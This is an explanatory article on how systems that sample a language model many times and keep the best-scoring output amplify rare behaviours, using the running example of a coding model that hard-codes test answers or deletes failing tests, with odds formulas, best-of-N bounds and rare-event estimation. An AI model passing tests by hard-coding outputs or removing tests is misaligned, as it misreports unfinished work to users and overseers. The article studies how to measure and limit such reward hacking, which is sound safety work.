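# How selection among many model calls amplifies rare tendencies

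## Systems that call a model many times and keep the best result

Many AI systems call a language model several times on the same task, score the answers and keep the one with the highest score. This improves the output as long as the scores track quality. But if the model occasionally does something unwanted that scores well, the system will repeatedly select it, so behaviour that is rare in the model can become common in the system's output.

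Suppose a user gives a coding assistant a programming problem and five tests that the system can run (the visible tests). In 1% of attempts, the model writes code that passes the visible tests without solving the problem. For example, the code might return stored answers for the five test inputs and fail on any others. In the other 99% of attempts, the model either solves the problem or writes code that fails the visible tests. Someone who calls the model once per problem would get code that passes without solving the problem about once in a hundred problems.

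Suppose the model runs inside a system that keeps making attempts until one passes, and the problem is so hard that only 1% of attempts solve it. Out of 1,000 attempts, about 10 solve the problem, 10 pass without solving it and 980 fail. The system discards the failures, so about half of the attempts it could return are fake. With the same model and tests, on an easy problem that 500 of the 1,000 attempts solve, the 10 fakes make up only about 2% of the passes.

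A *tendency* is a kind of behaviour that a model shows in some fraction of its outputs. It can be bad, like passing tests without solving the problem, or good, like admitting failure. The *base rate* is the fraction of single, unselected outputs that show the tendency, 1% in the example. A *candidate* is one of the outputs the system chooses from. An *evaluator* scores or accepts candidates. It can be a set of unit tests, a simulator, a second language model, or a person reading the code. Other names for it in papers are verifier, selector and judge. The evaluator's score is a *proxy score* because it stands in for true quality. *Reward hacking* means getting a high proxy score without doing the work the score is meant to measure.

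### Why one prompt gives many answers

None of this could happen if a model always answered the same prompt in the same way. Language models write one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step, as Hydari and Iqbal (2026) explain in *The Token Not Taken*, a tutorial on why AI agents behave differently from run to run, the model computes a raw score for every token in a vocabulary of tens or hundreds of thousands. A procedure called the decoder turns the scores into probabilities and usually draws the next token at random. With $z_i$ for the score of token $i$ and $T$ for a setting called temperature, the probability is

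$$P(i,T)=\frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Suppose that only two continuations matter at one point in the coding task. One leads to an honest solution and the other to a table of stored answers, and the honest one scores 4.6 points higher. The decoder picks the bad continuation about 1% of the time at temperature 1, 9% at temperature 2, and 0.01% at temperature 0.5. Many systems also exclude unlikely tokens. A common setting keeps only the most likely tokens that together hold 95% of the probability. At temperature 1, this would remove the bad continuation completely, but it would have much less effect on a tendency that depends on many small choices spread over a long answer.

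Lowering the temperature does not remove all variation between calls. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) distinguishes the deliberate randomness of sampling from an unintended kind, in which identical requests to a commercial model often get slightly different log probabilities. This happens because the provider computes each request in a batch with other people's requests and may send successive requests to different processors.

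For an *agent*, a model that works in a loop with tools, the differences between runs grow as the work goes on. Hydari and Iqbal's running example is a customer-support agent. Given the same message, one run asks a clarifying question, another looks up the account and a third recommends passing the case to a human. A coding agent can diverge in the same way. One attempt starts by reading the problem and another by opening the test file, and each attempt's later steps build on its first.

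A base rate therefore depends on the model, its prompt, its settings and the kind of task, and measured rates vary a great deal. *EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark for reward hacking by coding agents, reports that agents hard-coded test cases at rates between 0% and 2.1% in one set of measurements and between 22% and 44% in another. The example's 1% lies within the lower range. At 44%, bad output is common even without selection. Amplification by selection matters most when the rate is low and a few trial runs show no problem.

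### Filters, best-of-N and choice at every turn

The simplest form of selection is a *filter*, which keeps any candidate that the evaluator accepts. The coding system above is a filter because it runs the tests, discards failures and tries again. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) distinguish filtering from ranking. A filter judges each candidate on its own against a fixed criterion, so a system can keep sampling indefinitely until something passes. The reliability of the result depends on the evaluator. A proof checker accepts only correct proofs, whereas unit tests check a limited number of cases and a language-model judge can be wrong. To measure how much bad code gets through, Stroebl and colleagues filtered solutions with the original tests of a coding benchmark, then ran those that passed on a much larger hidden set. A wrong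 candidate that the evaluator passes is a *false acceptance*, whether it is a genuine attempt with a bug that the tests miss or a table of stored answers.

*Best-of-N* draws N candidates and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, notes that when several candidates share the top score, the system picks among them at random. If the score is the number of visible tests passed, the fake solution and the real one tie at the top, and the system may pick either. A finer score breaks the tie, but it could favor either solution. Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, had a language model compare finished attempts at tasks in a computer terminal, and found that an ordinary judge, which gives a single whole-number score, produced ties 27% of the time. Their evaluator instead averages over all the scores the judging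 model might have given, weighted by their probabilities, and then runs a tournament among the candidates. Whether this helps against fake solutions depends on what the judge rewards, and a judge that favors short, tidy code might well score the table of stored answers higher.

Systems often combine two selection methods. CodeMonkeys, a 2025 system from Stanford for repairing software, had a model write 10 candidate edits for each reported issue, and a test for each edit. It kept the three edits that passed the most tests, and a separate selection step chose the final one.

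The third form selects among actions within a single attempt. In *On Turn-Level Best-of-N Sampling for Scaling LLM Agents* (Bhandari, Gupta and colleagues, 2026), one model proposes N possible actions at every turn of an agent's work, usually terminal commands. A second model reads the proposals as a list and picks one. Only that action runs, and its result joins the history before the next turn. With four or eight proposals per turn, the two models together wrote between 3.6 and 8.7 times as much text as an agent working alone.

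Choosing among candidate actions at every turn has a practical advantage over best-of-N on finished attempts, which needs N copies of the environment. A laboratory can supply those copies on a benchmark, but an agent working directly on someone's laptop has only the one laptop. The two methods also affect rare tendencies differently. Best-of-N selects among attempts that are already complete, while choosing at every turn changes what the agent sees next. A mild preference for one kind of action is therefore applied dozens of times in a single piece of work, before anyone has run the tests. If the selector slightly favours opening the test file early, the agent will spend more of its time in situations where it is more likely to hard-code answers.

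### Where such systems run in 2026

Some commercial coding tools include this feature. OpenAI's *Command line options*, the reference page for its coding agent Codex, lists a best-of-N setting that runs one to four attempts at a cloud task, with a default of one. Cursor's *Worktrees* describes a command in the company's code editor that gives the same task to several different models at once, each in its own copy of the project, after which the user picks a winner. According to *Cursor 3*, an announcement on the company's forum, a parent agent comments on the results before the user chooses. In both products a person makes the final choice, so how well the selection works depends partly on how carefully that person reads the competing versions.

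Research systems automate the choice and draw more candidates. Kwok and colleagues applied their evaluator to robotics and medical tasks as well as coding, and built extensions for Codex and for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Other systems select over a longer period, keeping the best-scoring version of a program or agent and building the next version from it. The evidence on how this affects reward hacking is mixed. *SpecBench* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents on long tasks, suggests that keeping the best version so far can amplify over-optimisation of the score. But in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026), which used a numeric grade to select among successive rewrites of an agent, reward hacking declined along the lineage.

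### Training, scale of use and messages between agents

Three other processes can also make a rare behaviour common, or make it look common, and they call for different remedies.

Training changes the model's weights, so its effects show up even in a single call. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) describes a typical set-up, in which four open models went through 500 steps of reinforcement learning on programming problems. Most of the reward signal came from a leaky evaluator that a program could fool, while a strict evaluator only audited the results. Selection leaves the weights unchanged, so if an engineer takes the coding model out of its system and calls it once, the rate is 1% again. Wahi adds that training can lead a model to produce behaviour so unlikely that nobody would ever have sampled it otherwise, whereas best-of-N can only return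 something the model produced. Selection can also affect training, because developers use filters to collect training data, and a wrongly accepted output in that data can teach the model to produce more like it.

With enough users, even a rare event will happen to someone. If a million people each call the coding model once, about 10,000 of them get a fake solution. That may be a serious problem, but each user's risk is still 1%, and the typical output is still honest. A system that makes 100 calls per problem and returns one at random also returns a fake 1% of the time. The rate changes only when the system chooses among the candidates by score. With that selection, half of the accepted answers to the hard problem above are fake, even if only one person uses the system.

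Messages between agents are the hardest to tell apart from selection, because both occur in systems that run many attempts at once. Suppose one agent finds that a table of stored answers passes, and writes this in a notes file that the other agents read. The others are then working from a different prompt, and their rate of hard-coding may be far above 1% before any evaluator has seen their code. In plain best-of-N, no candidate sees another's output. Messages and selection can also combine, for example when a system copies its best-scoring attempt into the instructions for the next round. An engineer who suspects that messages are the cause can rerun the attempts without the shared file and count the hard-coded solutions again.

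### A result that no component aims at

In the coding example, the system returns fake solutions most of the time even though no part of it is trying to cheat. The model solves the problem or fails openly in 99 attempts out of 100, and the selector is a few lines of code that check whether the tests passed. Wahi makes the general point that an optimiser need not represent the evaluator's weakness, because keeping high-scoring outputs is enough to concentrate probability on outputs that exploit it. This holds even when the selector is a language model with good instructions. Bhandari and colleagues told theirs to choose the action most likely to make genuine progress on the task, but a selector with those instructions would still favour a fake solution that it mistook for progress.

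The model may still write out a plan to fool the tests within the one bad attempt, so it would be odd to say that nothing in that attempt is meant to cheat. But nobody planned how often the user receives such attempts, which makes the problem hard to catch by inspecting the parts one at a time. Someone who reads 20 single outputs of the coding model has an 82% chance of seeing no fake solution, and someone who reads the selection code will find that it works as intended.

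How much selection amplifies a tendency depends mainly on the base rate, the evaluator's preference and the number of candidates. The evaluator's preference is how much more readily it accepts or rewards a candidate with the tendency than one without it. In the example, the tests accept every fake solution, because passing them is part of the definition of a fake solution. They accept only about 1% of other attempts on the hard problem, a preference of roughly 99 to 1, and about half on the easy problem, a preference of about 2 to 1. The number of candidates matters because a system cannot return something it never drew. Whatever the evaluator's preference, four attempts include at least one fake solution less than 4% of the time, while 100 attempts include one 63% of the time.

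## Calculating how far selection raises a tendency

### Filters multiply the odds

To work out what a filter does to a tendency, count the candidates that get through it. Let $p$ be the base rate. Suppose the evaluator accepts a candidate that shows the tendency with probability $a$, and a candidate that does not with probability $b$. Then a fraction $pa$ of all candidates show the tendency and pass, while a fraction $(1-p)b$ pass without showing it. Write $p'$ for the tendency's rate among accepted outputs. Dividing the first fraction by the second gives

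$$\frac{p'}{1-p'}=\frac{p}{1-p}\times\frac{a}{b}$$

The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it does not, so a 1% tendency has odds of 1 to 99. The filter multiplies these odds by the *selection ratio*, $a/b$, which measures how strongly the evaluator prefers the tendency. *Odds Law* (2026), a paper on building reliable systems out of unreliable parts, derives the same rule for correctness. Passing a check multiplies the odds that an answer is right by the check's acceptance rate for right answers divided by its acceptance rate for wrong ones.

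In the coding example, 1% of attempts are fake solutions and all of the fakes pass, so $a=1$. The table shows what happens as the task gets harder and fewer of the other attempts pass.

| Other attempts that pass | Selection ratio | Fakes among accepted outputs |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 2.0% |
| 5% | 20 | 17% |
| 1% | 100 | 50% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 91% |

The model cheats equally often in every row and the tests are equally easy to fool, so the share of hacks rises only because honest solutions become rarer. Hacks that are rare overall therefore make up most of the passing solutions on hard tasks, which are also the tasks where people have most reason to make many attempts. The real effect may be stronger than the table shows, since a model may well cheat more often when it is stuck.

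On any one task, making more attempts does not change these shares. A single attempt passes with probability $q=pa+(1-p)b$, and *Odds Law* gives the chance of delivering anything within $T$ attempts as $1-(1-q)^T$. In the third row, $q$ is about 2%, so the system delivers an answer 18% of the time with 10 attempts and 87% with 100. Half of the delivered answers are fake in both cases, because an accepted candidate is equally likely to be fake whichever attempt produced it.

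Across a mixture of tasks, the share of fakes does change with the number of attempts. Suppose half of a system's tasks belong to the first row of the table and half to the last. With one attempt per task, 3.9% of accepted outputs are fake, since almost all accepted outputs come from easy tasks. With up to 100 attempts per task, the system delivers an answer on about two-thirds of the hard tasks, usually a fake one, and the overall share of fakes rises to 38%. An engineer who raised the retry limit would see many more tasks "solved" and could easily miss that most of the new solutions are fake.

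The constant share on a single task also depends on each attempt being independent of the earlier ones. In many systems, though, the model is shown why its last attempt failed. *Maestro Order* (Aksu, 2026), the applied companion to *Odds Law*, warns that a checker's rate of false acceptance tends to rise under sustained optimisation, as the generator finds outputs that the checker wrongly accepts. If a coding agent reads the failed test's expected output before trying again, it may become more likely to store that output in its code. The base rate then rises from one attempt to the next, and the formula needs a different $p$ for each.

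With several filters in a row, the selection ratios multiply if the filters make their errors independently. In the third row, half of the accepted outputs are fake. Adding a judge that accepts every honest solution but misses half of the fakes lowers the fake share to about 34%. A second independent judge of the same quality lowers it to 20%, and a third to 11%. But if all three judges miss the same fakes, the share stays at 34%. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) models the cases in between by letting the probability of false acceptance vary from one error to another. The errors that remain after several checks are the ones the checks are most likely to miss, so each further check removes a smaller fraction of them.

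### Best-of-N when the tendency always ranks first

A filter stops as soon as something passes. Best-of-N compares all the candidates, so the number of candidates matters even on a single task. The simplest case is a tendency that always outscores everything else. The system then returns an output with the tendency whenever at least one of the $N$ candidates shows it, which happens with probability

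$$p_N=1-(1-p)^N$$

A tendency that appears in 1% of outputs appears in about 10% of selected outputs at $N=10$, 63% at $N=100$ and 95% at $N=300$. For a small base rate $p$, the selected output shows the tendency half the time once $N$ is about $0.7/p$. That is about 70 candidates for a 1% tendency and 7,000 for one that appears once in 10,000 outputs.

These figures do not depend on how hard the task is. On an easy task where half of the honest attempts pass, the filter returned a fake only 2% of the time. A system that instead draws 100 candidates and ranks them with a score that rates fakes slightly higher returns a fake 63% of the time, even though about 50 of the candidates are honest solutions that pass.

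The formula assumes that the $N$ candidates are independent and that $p$ is the base rate on the specific task. In *When More Sampling Hurts*, Bay and Yearick (2026) found that repeated attempts at the same problem were close to independent, but that success rates differed a lot between problems. If tendencies vary in the same way, using an average base rate gives the wrong answer. Suppose a model hacks 10% of the time on one task in ten and never on the rest. Its average rate is 1%, for which the formula gives a 63% chance of a hack with best-of-100, but best-of-100 can return a hack on at most 10% of tasks. More candidates would not raise that limit, since the model never hacks on the other tasks.

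### No behaviour rises more than N-fold

The *amplification factor* is the tendency's rate among selected outputs divided by its base rate, $p$. Under best-of-N it is at most $N$. The output is one of the $N$ candidates, so it can show the tendency only if at least one candidate does. The probability of that is at most the sum of the candidates' individual probabilities, which is $Np$. This bound holds for any evaluator, even if the candidates are not independent. It also holds for soft selection, which chooses among the candidates at random, with higher-scoring ones more likely. Codex allows four attempts, so a tendency with a 1% base rate can appear in at most 4% of selected outputs, whatever the person choosing prefers.

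Each individual output obeys the same limit, as a formula from Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, shows. Let $F(y)$ be the probability that a single draw scores no higher than output $y$, and $F^-(y)$ the probability that it scores strictly lower. If no two outputs have the same score, best-of-N returns $y$ with probability

$$F(y)^N-F^-(y)^N$$

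$F(y)$ and $F^-(y)$ differ by the base probability of $y$. Raising both to the power $N$ multiplies this difference by at most $N$, because the slope of $x^N$ is never greater than $N$ between 0 and 1.

A filter has no fixed number of candidates, but it has a similar limit. Its amplification factor is $a/q$, which is at most $1/q$, the average number of attempts needed to get one accepted output. On the task where other attempts pass 1% of the time, this limit is about 50, and the fake solutions reach it because they always pass, rising from 1% to 50%. The same reasoning applies to a quantilizer, which picks at random from a fixed top fraction of outputs. If that fraction is the top 5%, no behaviour can become more than 20 times as common.

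Researchers often describe the effect of best-of-N on the whole range of outputs with a single number, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For each output that the system might return, take the logarithm of how many times likelier selection has made it, then average over the outputs that the system does return. To calculate this for best-of-N, line up all possible outputs by score and let $u$ be an output's position between 0 and 1. A single draw is equally likely to fall anywhere on the line. The best of $N$ draws has density $Nu^{N-1}$, so the divergence is

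$$\int_0^1 Nu^{N-1}\log\left(Nu^{N-1}\right)du=\log N-\frac{N-1}{N}$$

With natural logarithms this is 1.4 at $N=10$, 3.6 at $N=100$ and 5.9 at $N=1{,}000$. Beirami and colleagues proved that the expression is only an upper bound, although many papers had used it as an exact value. Their proof assumes that there are finitely many outputs and that each has a unique score. The bound is close when the model is unlikely to repeat an output among its $N$ draws, which requires $N^2\delta$ to be much smaller than 1, where $\delta$ is the probability of the most likely output. Long pieces of code usually meet this condition, but short answers often do not. Beirami and colleagues give the example of a model with two equally likely outputs. Selection can at most double the probability of the better one, so the true divergence never exceeds $\log 2$, or about 0.69, while the expression grows without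 limit as $N$ increases.

The KL divergence is a poor guide to how far selection raises a single rare tendency. For a 1% tendency and $N=100$, a divergence of 3.6 would allow the tendency to reach 87%, but counting candidates shows that it cannot pass 63%. The divergence can also be small when a rare tendency grows a lot. A rise from 0.01% to 1% makes a tendency a hundred times as common, but can add as little as about 0.04 to the divergence. Beirami and colleagues treat a small divergence as a sign that selection has largely preserved the model's capabilities, which is reasonable for behaviour that makes up most of the output.

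### A lead in score that does not guarantee a win

Most tendencies score higher on average without always coming first. The density $Nu^{N-1}$ handles this case as well. If ties are negligible, the amplification factor is

$$\frac{p_N}{p}=N\times\text{average of }u^{N-1}\text{ over outputs with the tendency}$$

With two candidates, this is twice the tendency's average position on the line, so the tendency becomes more common if its outputs rank above the middle on average. As $N$ grows, $u^{N-1}$ falls to nearly zero everywhere except close to the top, so the result comes to depend on how often the tendency appears among the very highest scores rather than on its average position. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026), a study of why training on human feedback can make models too ready to agree with their users, proves the equivalent result that the change in a behaviour's rate is $N$ times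 the covariance between the behaviour and $u^{N-1}$.

Suppose now that scores follow a normal distribution, and that outputs with the tendency score one standard deviation higher on average than the rest. If we measure scores in standard deviations above the average of the other outputs, an output with the tendency is $e^{s-1/2}$ times as likely to score $s$ as one without it. This advantage grows exponentially with the score, but the winning score grows very slowly with $N$. The best of 100 outputs without the tendency scores about 2.5 on average, and the best of 10,000 only about 3.9. Multiplying the odds of a 1% tendency by $e^{s-1/2}$ at those two scores gives rates of about 7% and 22%.

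This shortcut runs slightly low because the winning score varies and the tendency benefits most when it is unusually high. The exact rate is

$$p_N=\int N\,F(s)^{N-1}\,p\,\varphi(s-1)\,ds,\qquad F(s)=(1-p)\,\Phi(s)+p\,\Phi(s-1)$$

where $\varphi$ and $\Phi$ are the density and the cumulative probability of the standard normal distribution. Numerical integration gives 7.8% at $N=100$ and 24% at $N=10{,}000$. The table compares this case with a tendency that always ranks first, and with one whose scores have the same average as the others' but a spread 1.5 times as wide.

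| Candidates | Always ranks first | Leads by one standard deviation | Same average, wider spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 3.4% | 1.8% |
| 100 | 63% | 7.8% | 5.2% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 15% | 16% |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | 24% | 42% |

A small number of trials will show that a tendency scores better on average, but it may not show whether the tendency always wins. The second and third columns differ on this point, and at $N=100$ it is the difference between 8% and 63%.

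### Why a wider spread of scores also wins

The last column shows a tendency that the evaluator does not favour on average. Its outputs are as likely to score badly as to score well, but their scores are more widely spread. Best-of-N discards the low scores, and the wider spread produces more unusually high ones. At 1,000 candidates this tendency has overtaken the one with a higher average, and at 10,000 it is well ahead.

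Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, prove the general result for right and wrong answers. If both groups have normally distributed scores, the group with the larger spread eventually wins almost every time, even if its average is lower. Best-of-N can therefore improve at first, while the higher average of the right answers decides the outcome, and then get worse as the wrong answers' wider spread takes over. Yano and colleagues estimate where this happens by comparing the typical highest scores of the two groups. With $\mu_c$ and $\sigma_c$ for the mean and standard deviation of the correct answers' scores and $\mu_w$ and $\sigma_w$ for those of the wrong ones, the turning point is

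$$n^*=\exp\left(\frac{(\mu_c-\mu_w)^2}{2(\sigma_w-\sigma_c)^2}\right)$$

This formula leaves out the base rate. Yano and colleagues considered correcting for the sizes of the two groups but did not, because the correction made very little difference to accuracy in their tests. For a rare tendency, the omission can cause a large error. If a tendency has a 1% base rate and its scores average one standard deviation lower than the others' and spread 1.5 times as wide, the formula puts the turning point at about 7 candidates. In a direct calculation that includes the base rate, the tendency does not win half the time until $N$ is around two million. The number is so much larger because the system needs about 100 candidates to draw one with the tendency, and many more to draw one with an exceptional score.

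This pattern seems to be common. Yano and colleagues had six reward models, which are models trained to score answers, rate 10,000 answers per problem. Across the six models and three sets of maths answers, right answers had the higher average score in all 18 combinations, and wrong answers had the wider spread in 16. Real scores are only roughly normal, though, and at large $N$ the result depends on the far tail. A few hundred scored outputs are too few to show what the top one in 10,000 looks like, so the lower rows of the table are better read as illustrations than as forecasts.

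A tendency's rate can also change direction more than once as the number of candidates grows. In one hypothetical case, 0.9% of all outputs show a tendency and rank between the 50th and 90th percentiles, while another 0.01% show the same tendency and outrank everything else. The tendency's rate is 0.9% with one candidate and 1.4% with three. At 30 candidates it falls to 0.4%, because good but unexceptional outputs rarely win. At 10,000 it is 63%, because the candidates usually include one of the very rare top scorers, which then wins. Tests with 3 and 30 candidates may therefore not reveal what happens at 10,000. This example conflicts with a theorem in Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025). *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* states that, under best-of-N, the average of any bounded true reward either moves in one direction or turns exactly once. The tendency's rate is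 such an average, and here it turns twice, so the theorem must need a further condition on how the reward varies with the score.

### Ties and competing tendencies

Suppose the score is the number of visible tests passed. Fake solutions make up 1% of attempts and correct solutions 2%. Both pass every test, and all other attempts fail at least one. Best-of-N picks at random among the tied candidates, so one third of the passing outputs it returns are fake, however many candidates it draws. Drawing more candidates only makes it more likely that at least one passes. Fake solutions therefore make up about 9% of all outputs at $N=10$ and 32% at $N=100$, rising toward 33% as $N$ grows.

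*BOND* (2024), a paper on training a model to imitate best-of-N, gives the exact selection probability when outputs can tie. Write $p_<(y)$ for the probability that a draw scores strictly lower than $y$, $p_\le(y)$ for the probability that it scores no higher, and $\pi(y)$ for the base probability of $y$. Best-of-N then returns $y$ with probability

$$\pi(y)\,p_\le(y)^{N-1}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\frac{p_<(y)}{p_\le(y)}\right]^{i-1}$$

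Everything after $\pi(y)$ depends only on the score of $y$, so selection doesn't change the relative proportions of outputs with the same score. The fakes therefore remain exactly one third of the passes. The sum has $N$ terms, each at most 1, so the $N$-fold limit also holds when scores tie.

A designer might add a second criterion, such as code length, to break ties between fakes and correct solutions. If the criterion happens to favor fakes, a fake wins whenever one appears, and at $N=300$ the system returns a fake 95% of the time. If it favors correct solutions, a fake wins only when the system has drawn at least one fake and no correct solution, which has probability $0.98^N-0.97^N$. This probability is 8% at $N=10$, peaks at about 15% near $N=40$, and falls to 0.2% at $N=300$. With the same base rates and tests, the fake rate at $N=300$ is therefore 0.2%, 33% or 95%, depending on how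 the system chooses among candidates that the tests cannot tell apart.

Even when the criterion always prefers the correct solution, the rate of fakes peaks at a moderate number of candidates, above the rate for a single call, because those candidates often include a fake but nothing better. The same happens whenever a good behaviour is rare and a slightly worse imitation is about as common.

### Choosing at every turn

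When a system chooses among $N$ candidate actions at every turn of an agent's work, each choice can make an action at most $N$ times as likely. These limits multiply across turns, so a path that depends on $k$ such choices can become up to $N^k$ times as likely.

Suppose a coding agent can cheat only by opening the test file, copying the expected outputs, and writing them into a table. If the agent takes each step 10% of the time when it gets the opportunity, it completes all three in 0.1% of attempts. Best-of-4 selection among finished attempts can raise this to at most 0.4%. If a selector instead chooses among four independent proposals at each turn and always picks the step towards cheating when one is proposed, the agent takes each step 34% of the time and completes all three in 4.1% of attempts. This is 41 times the base rate, although the model writes about the same amount of text under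 both kinds of selection.

A weak preference also compounds over successive steps. If a selector makes each of 20 steps 20% more likely, the whole path becomes 38 times as likely. An engineer who checked the selector's decisions one at a time might reasonably ignore a 20% difference.

The limits multiply only when the tendency needs several favourable choices. If one action is enough, the overall amplification factor is still at most $N$. Suppose an agent has a 0.1% chance of deleting a failing test at each of 50 turns. Without selection, it deletes at least one test in 4.9% of attempts. With four proposals per turn and a selector that always prefers the deletion, this rises to 18%, a factor of 3.7. Selection at every turn is therefore most dangerous for tendencies that build up gradually, such as following a mistaken plan or drifting away from the user's instructions.

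Beirami and colleagues proved a corresponding result for the KL divergence. When a method writes an answer in blocks and applies best-of-N to each block, the upper bound is the bound for a single choice multiplied by the number of blocks. With four proposals at each of 50 turns, the bound is about 32, compared with 0.64 for choosing once among four finished attempts. Best-of-N on finished attempts would need around $10^{14}$ candidates to have a bound that large. A real selector may fall far below the bound, but the calculation shows why selection can be strong even with few proposals per turn.

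### When selection leaves a tendency alone

If the score is unrelated to the tendency, the rate stays at $p$. For a filter, this requires a selection ratio of 1. For best-of-N, outputs with the tendency must have the same distribution of scores as other outputs. Equal average scores are not enough, as the wider-spread example showed. A designer has to score outputs from the model to check either condition.

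Selection also does little when nearly everything passes. The amplification factor of a filter is at most $1/q$, so an evaluator that accepts 95% of candidates can make a tendency at most about 5% more common, for example by raising it from 1% to 1.05%. The same system may still amplify the tendency strongly on harder tasks, where $q$ is small.

A filter makes a tendency rarer if the evaluator accepts it less often than other behaviour. Best-of-N does the same when the tendency rarely appears among the top scores. If a set of tests catches three-quarters of fake solutions and accepts half of the other attempts, its selection ratio is 0.5, and a 1% rate of fakes falls to about 0.5%. But on a task where only 1% of the other attempts pass, the same tests have a selection ratio of 25, and the rate rises to 20%.

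Finally, a tendency with a low enough base rate stays rare even if the selector picks it whenever it appears. If it appears in one in a million outputs, it can appear in at most one in 10,000 selected outputs at $N=100$. But no finite number of clean test runs can prove that a base rate is exactly zero.

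## Estimating how often the tendency appears in single calls

### What a clean test can rule out

If an engineer calls the coding model 300 times, checks every attempt and finds no fake solutions, the base rate could still be about 1%, because a model that cheats 1% of the time goes 300 attempts without a fake about 5% of the time. By the *rule of three*, if $n$ independent samples contain no cases of a tendency, its base rate could be as high as about $3/n$, at 95% confidence. The rule comes from solving $(1-p)^n=0.05$ for the base rate $p$. For small $p$ the solution is close to $3/n$, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. With 20 clean samples, the exact upper limit is 14%.

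Some papers give a slightly higher limit. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) uses the Clopper–Pearson interval, an exact method that splits the 5% between a lower and an upper limit. When no cases appear in $n$ calls, its upper limit is $1-0.025^{1/n}$, or about $3.7/n$.

Selection greatly increases the number of samples a test needs, because in the worst case best-of-N multiplies a low base rate by almost $N$. To keep fakes below 1% of delivered outputs at $N=100$, the base rate must be below 0.01%, and showing that takes about 30,000 samples with no fakes. The same limit would take about 1,200 samples for Codex, which makes four attempts, and about 300,000 for a system that draws 1,000 candidates.

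A model that meets the limit can still fail this test. If its true rate is 0.005%, half of what the engineer allows, 30,000 samples have a 78% chance of including at least one fake. One fake raises the upper bound on the rate from $3/n$ to about $4.7/n$, so the engineer would have needed about 47,000 samples with only that one fake to show that the model meets the limit. Estimating the rate itself, rather than an upper bound, requires several fakes. Ten fakes in 10,000 samples give a 95% interval from about 0.05% to 0.18%.

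Test samples usually come from many tasks, and the rule of three then limits only the average rate across them. Suppose the 30,000 clean samples cover 1,000 tasks, 30 times each. The average delivered rate at $N=100$ stays below about 1%, because selection raises the rate on each task at most N-fold. But 30 clean samples on one task are consistent with a base rate as high as 9.5% there, and on such a task best-of-100 could return a fake nearly every time.

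### Detectors and rare events

The calculations so far assume that the engineer recognises every fake. In practice, a *detector* does the checking and may miss some. It could be a set of hidden tests, a language model that reads the code, or a person. Unlike the evaluator, the detector does not affect which candidate the system returns.

Suppose the detector catches 90% of fakes and wrongly flags 2% of other outputs. If 1% of 10,000 outputs are fakes, it flags 90 of the 100 fakes and 198 of the 9,900 other outputs. Only about 31% of the 288 flagged outputs are fakes, and an engineer who counted flags would report a rate of 2.9% instead of 1%.

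If the engineer knows the detector's error rates, a formula corrects the count. With $f$ for the fraction of outputs flagged, $s$ for the detector's sensitivity (the share of real cases it catches) and $\beta$ for its false-alarm rate,

$$p=\frac{f-\beta}{s-\beta}$$

This gives (0.0288 − 0.02)/(0.9 − 0.02), or 1%. But the result depends heavily on the false-alarm rate $\beta$. If $\beta$ were really 2.5%, the same count would imply a base rate of 0.4%. The correction is useless at a base rate of 0.01%, where the detector would flag about 200 outputs in 10,000 and on average one of them would be real.

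It is better for a person to read the flagged outputs, which in the first example means reading 288 programs instead of 10,000. This removes the false alarms but doesn't catch the fakes that the detector missed. To account for those, the number of clean samples needed rises from 30,000 to about 33,000 if the detector has 90% sensitivity, and to 60,000 if it has 50%. To measure sensitivity, the engineer needs outputs that are known to be fake. The engineer can easily get them by asking the model to cheat, although cheating on request may be easier to spot than unprompted cheating.

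Combining two checks also reduces false alarms, but it can make the detector miss some cases. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* counted an output as a hack only if a scan found one of three known tricks in the code and the program passed the leaky evaluator but failed the strict one. That rule would miss a table of stored answers, which would pass both evaluators because they ran the same test inputs. Some of the trained models did hard-code test cases.

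### Forecasting the riskiest tasks

An average rate says little about the few tasks on which selection does most damage. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, developed a way to predict how high the rate will be on the worst of many queries, most of which nobody has tested. They start with a few hundred queries and estimate, for each one, the probability that a single answer shows the unwanted behaviour. Write $p_i$ for this probability. They then take these steps:

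1. Convert each probability into a score, $\psi_i=-\log(-\log p_i)$, which spreads out the very small values.
2. Take the ten highest scores, and plot each against the logarithm of the fraction of queries that score higher.
3. Fit a straight line through the ten points.
4. Extend the line to the fraction $1/n$, where $n$ is the number of queries expected in real use, and convert the score back into a probability.

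The straight line is based on extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima. For many kinds of distribution, the far tail of the scores becomes approximately straight on this plot, which means that $-\log p$ shrinks by the same factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold. For example, if the riskiest query in 100 has a rate of 0.01% and the riskiest in 1,000 has a rate of 0.1%, then $-\log p$ has fallen from 9.2 to 6.9, a factor of 0.75. Applying that factor repeatedly gives about 0.6% for the riskiest query in 10,000 and 2% for the riskiest in 100,000. If the queries were coding tasks and the evaluator always preferred the fake, best-of-100 would return a fake on the riskiest of the 100,000 tasks about 87% of the time.

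To test the method, Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 questions about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They measured risk as the probability that a model would write one particular harmful sentence, which takes little compute to calculate. They used 100 to 1,000 questions to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 questions, then compared the forecasts with the true maximum. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, about a factor of 50, so some forecasts must have missed by far more. A simpler method, which fitted a log-normal curve to all the questions, had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude. It also underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the straight-line method.

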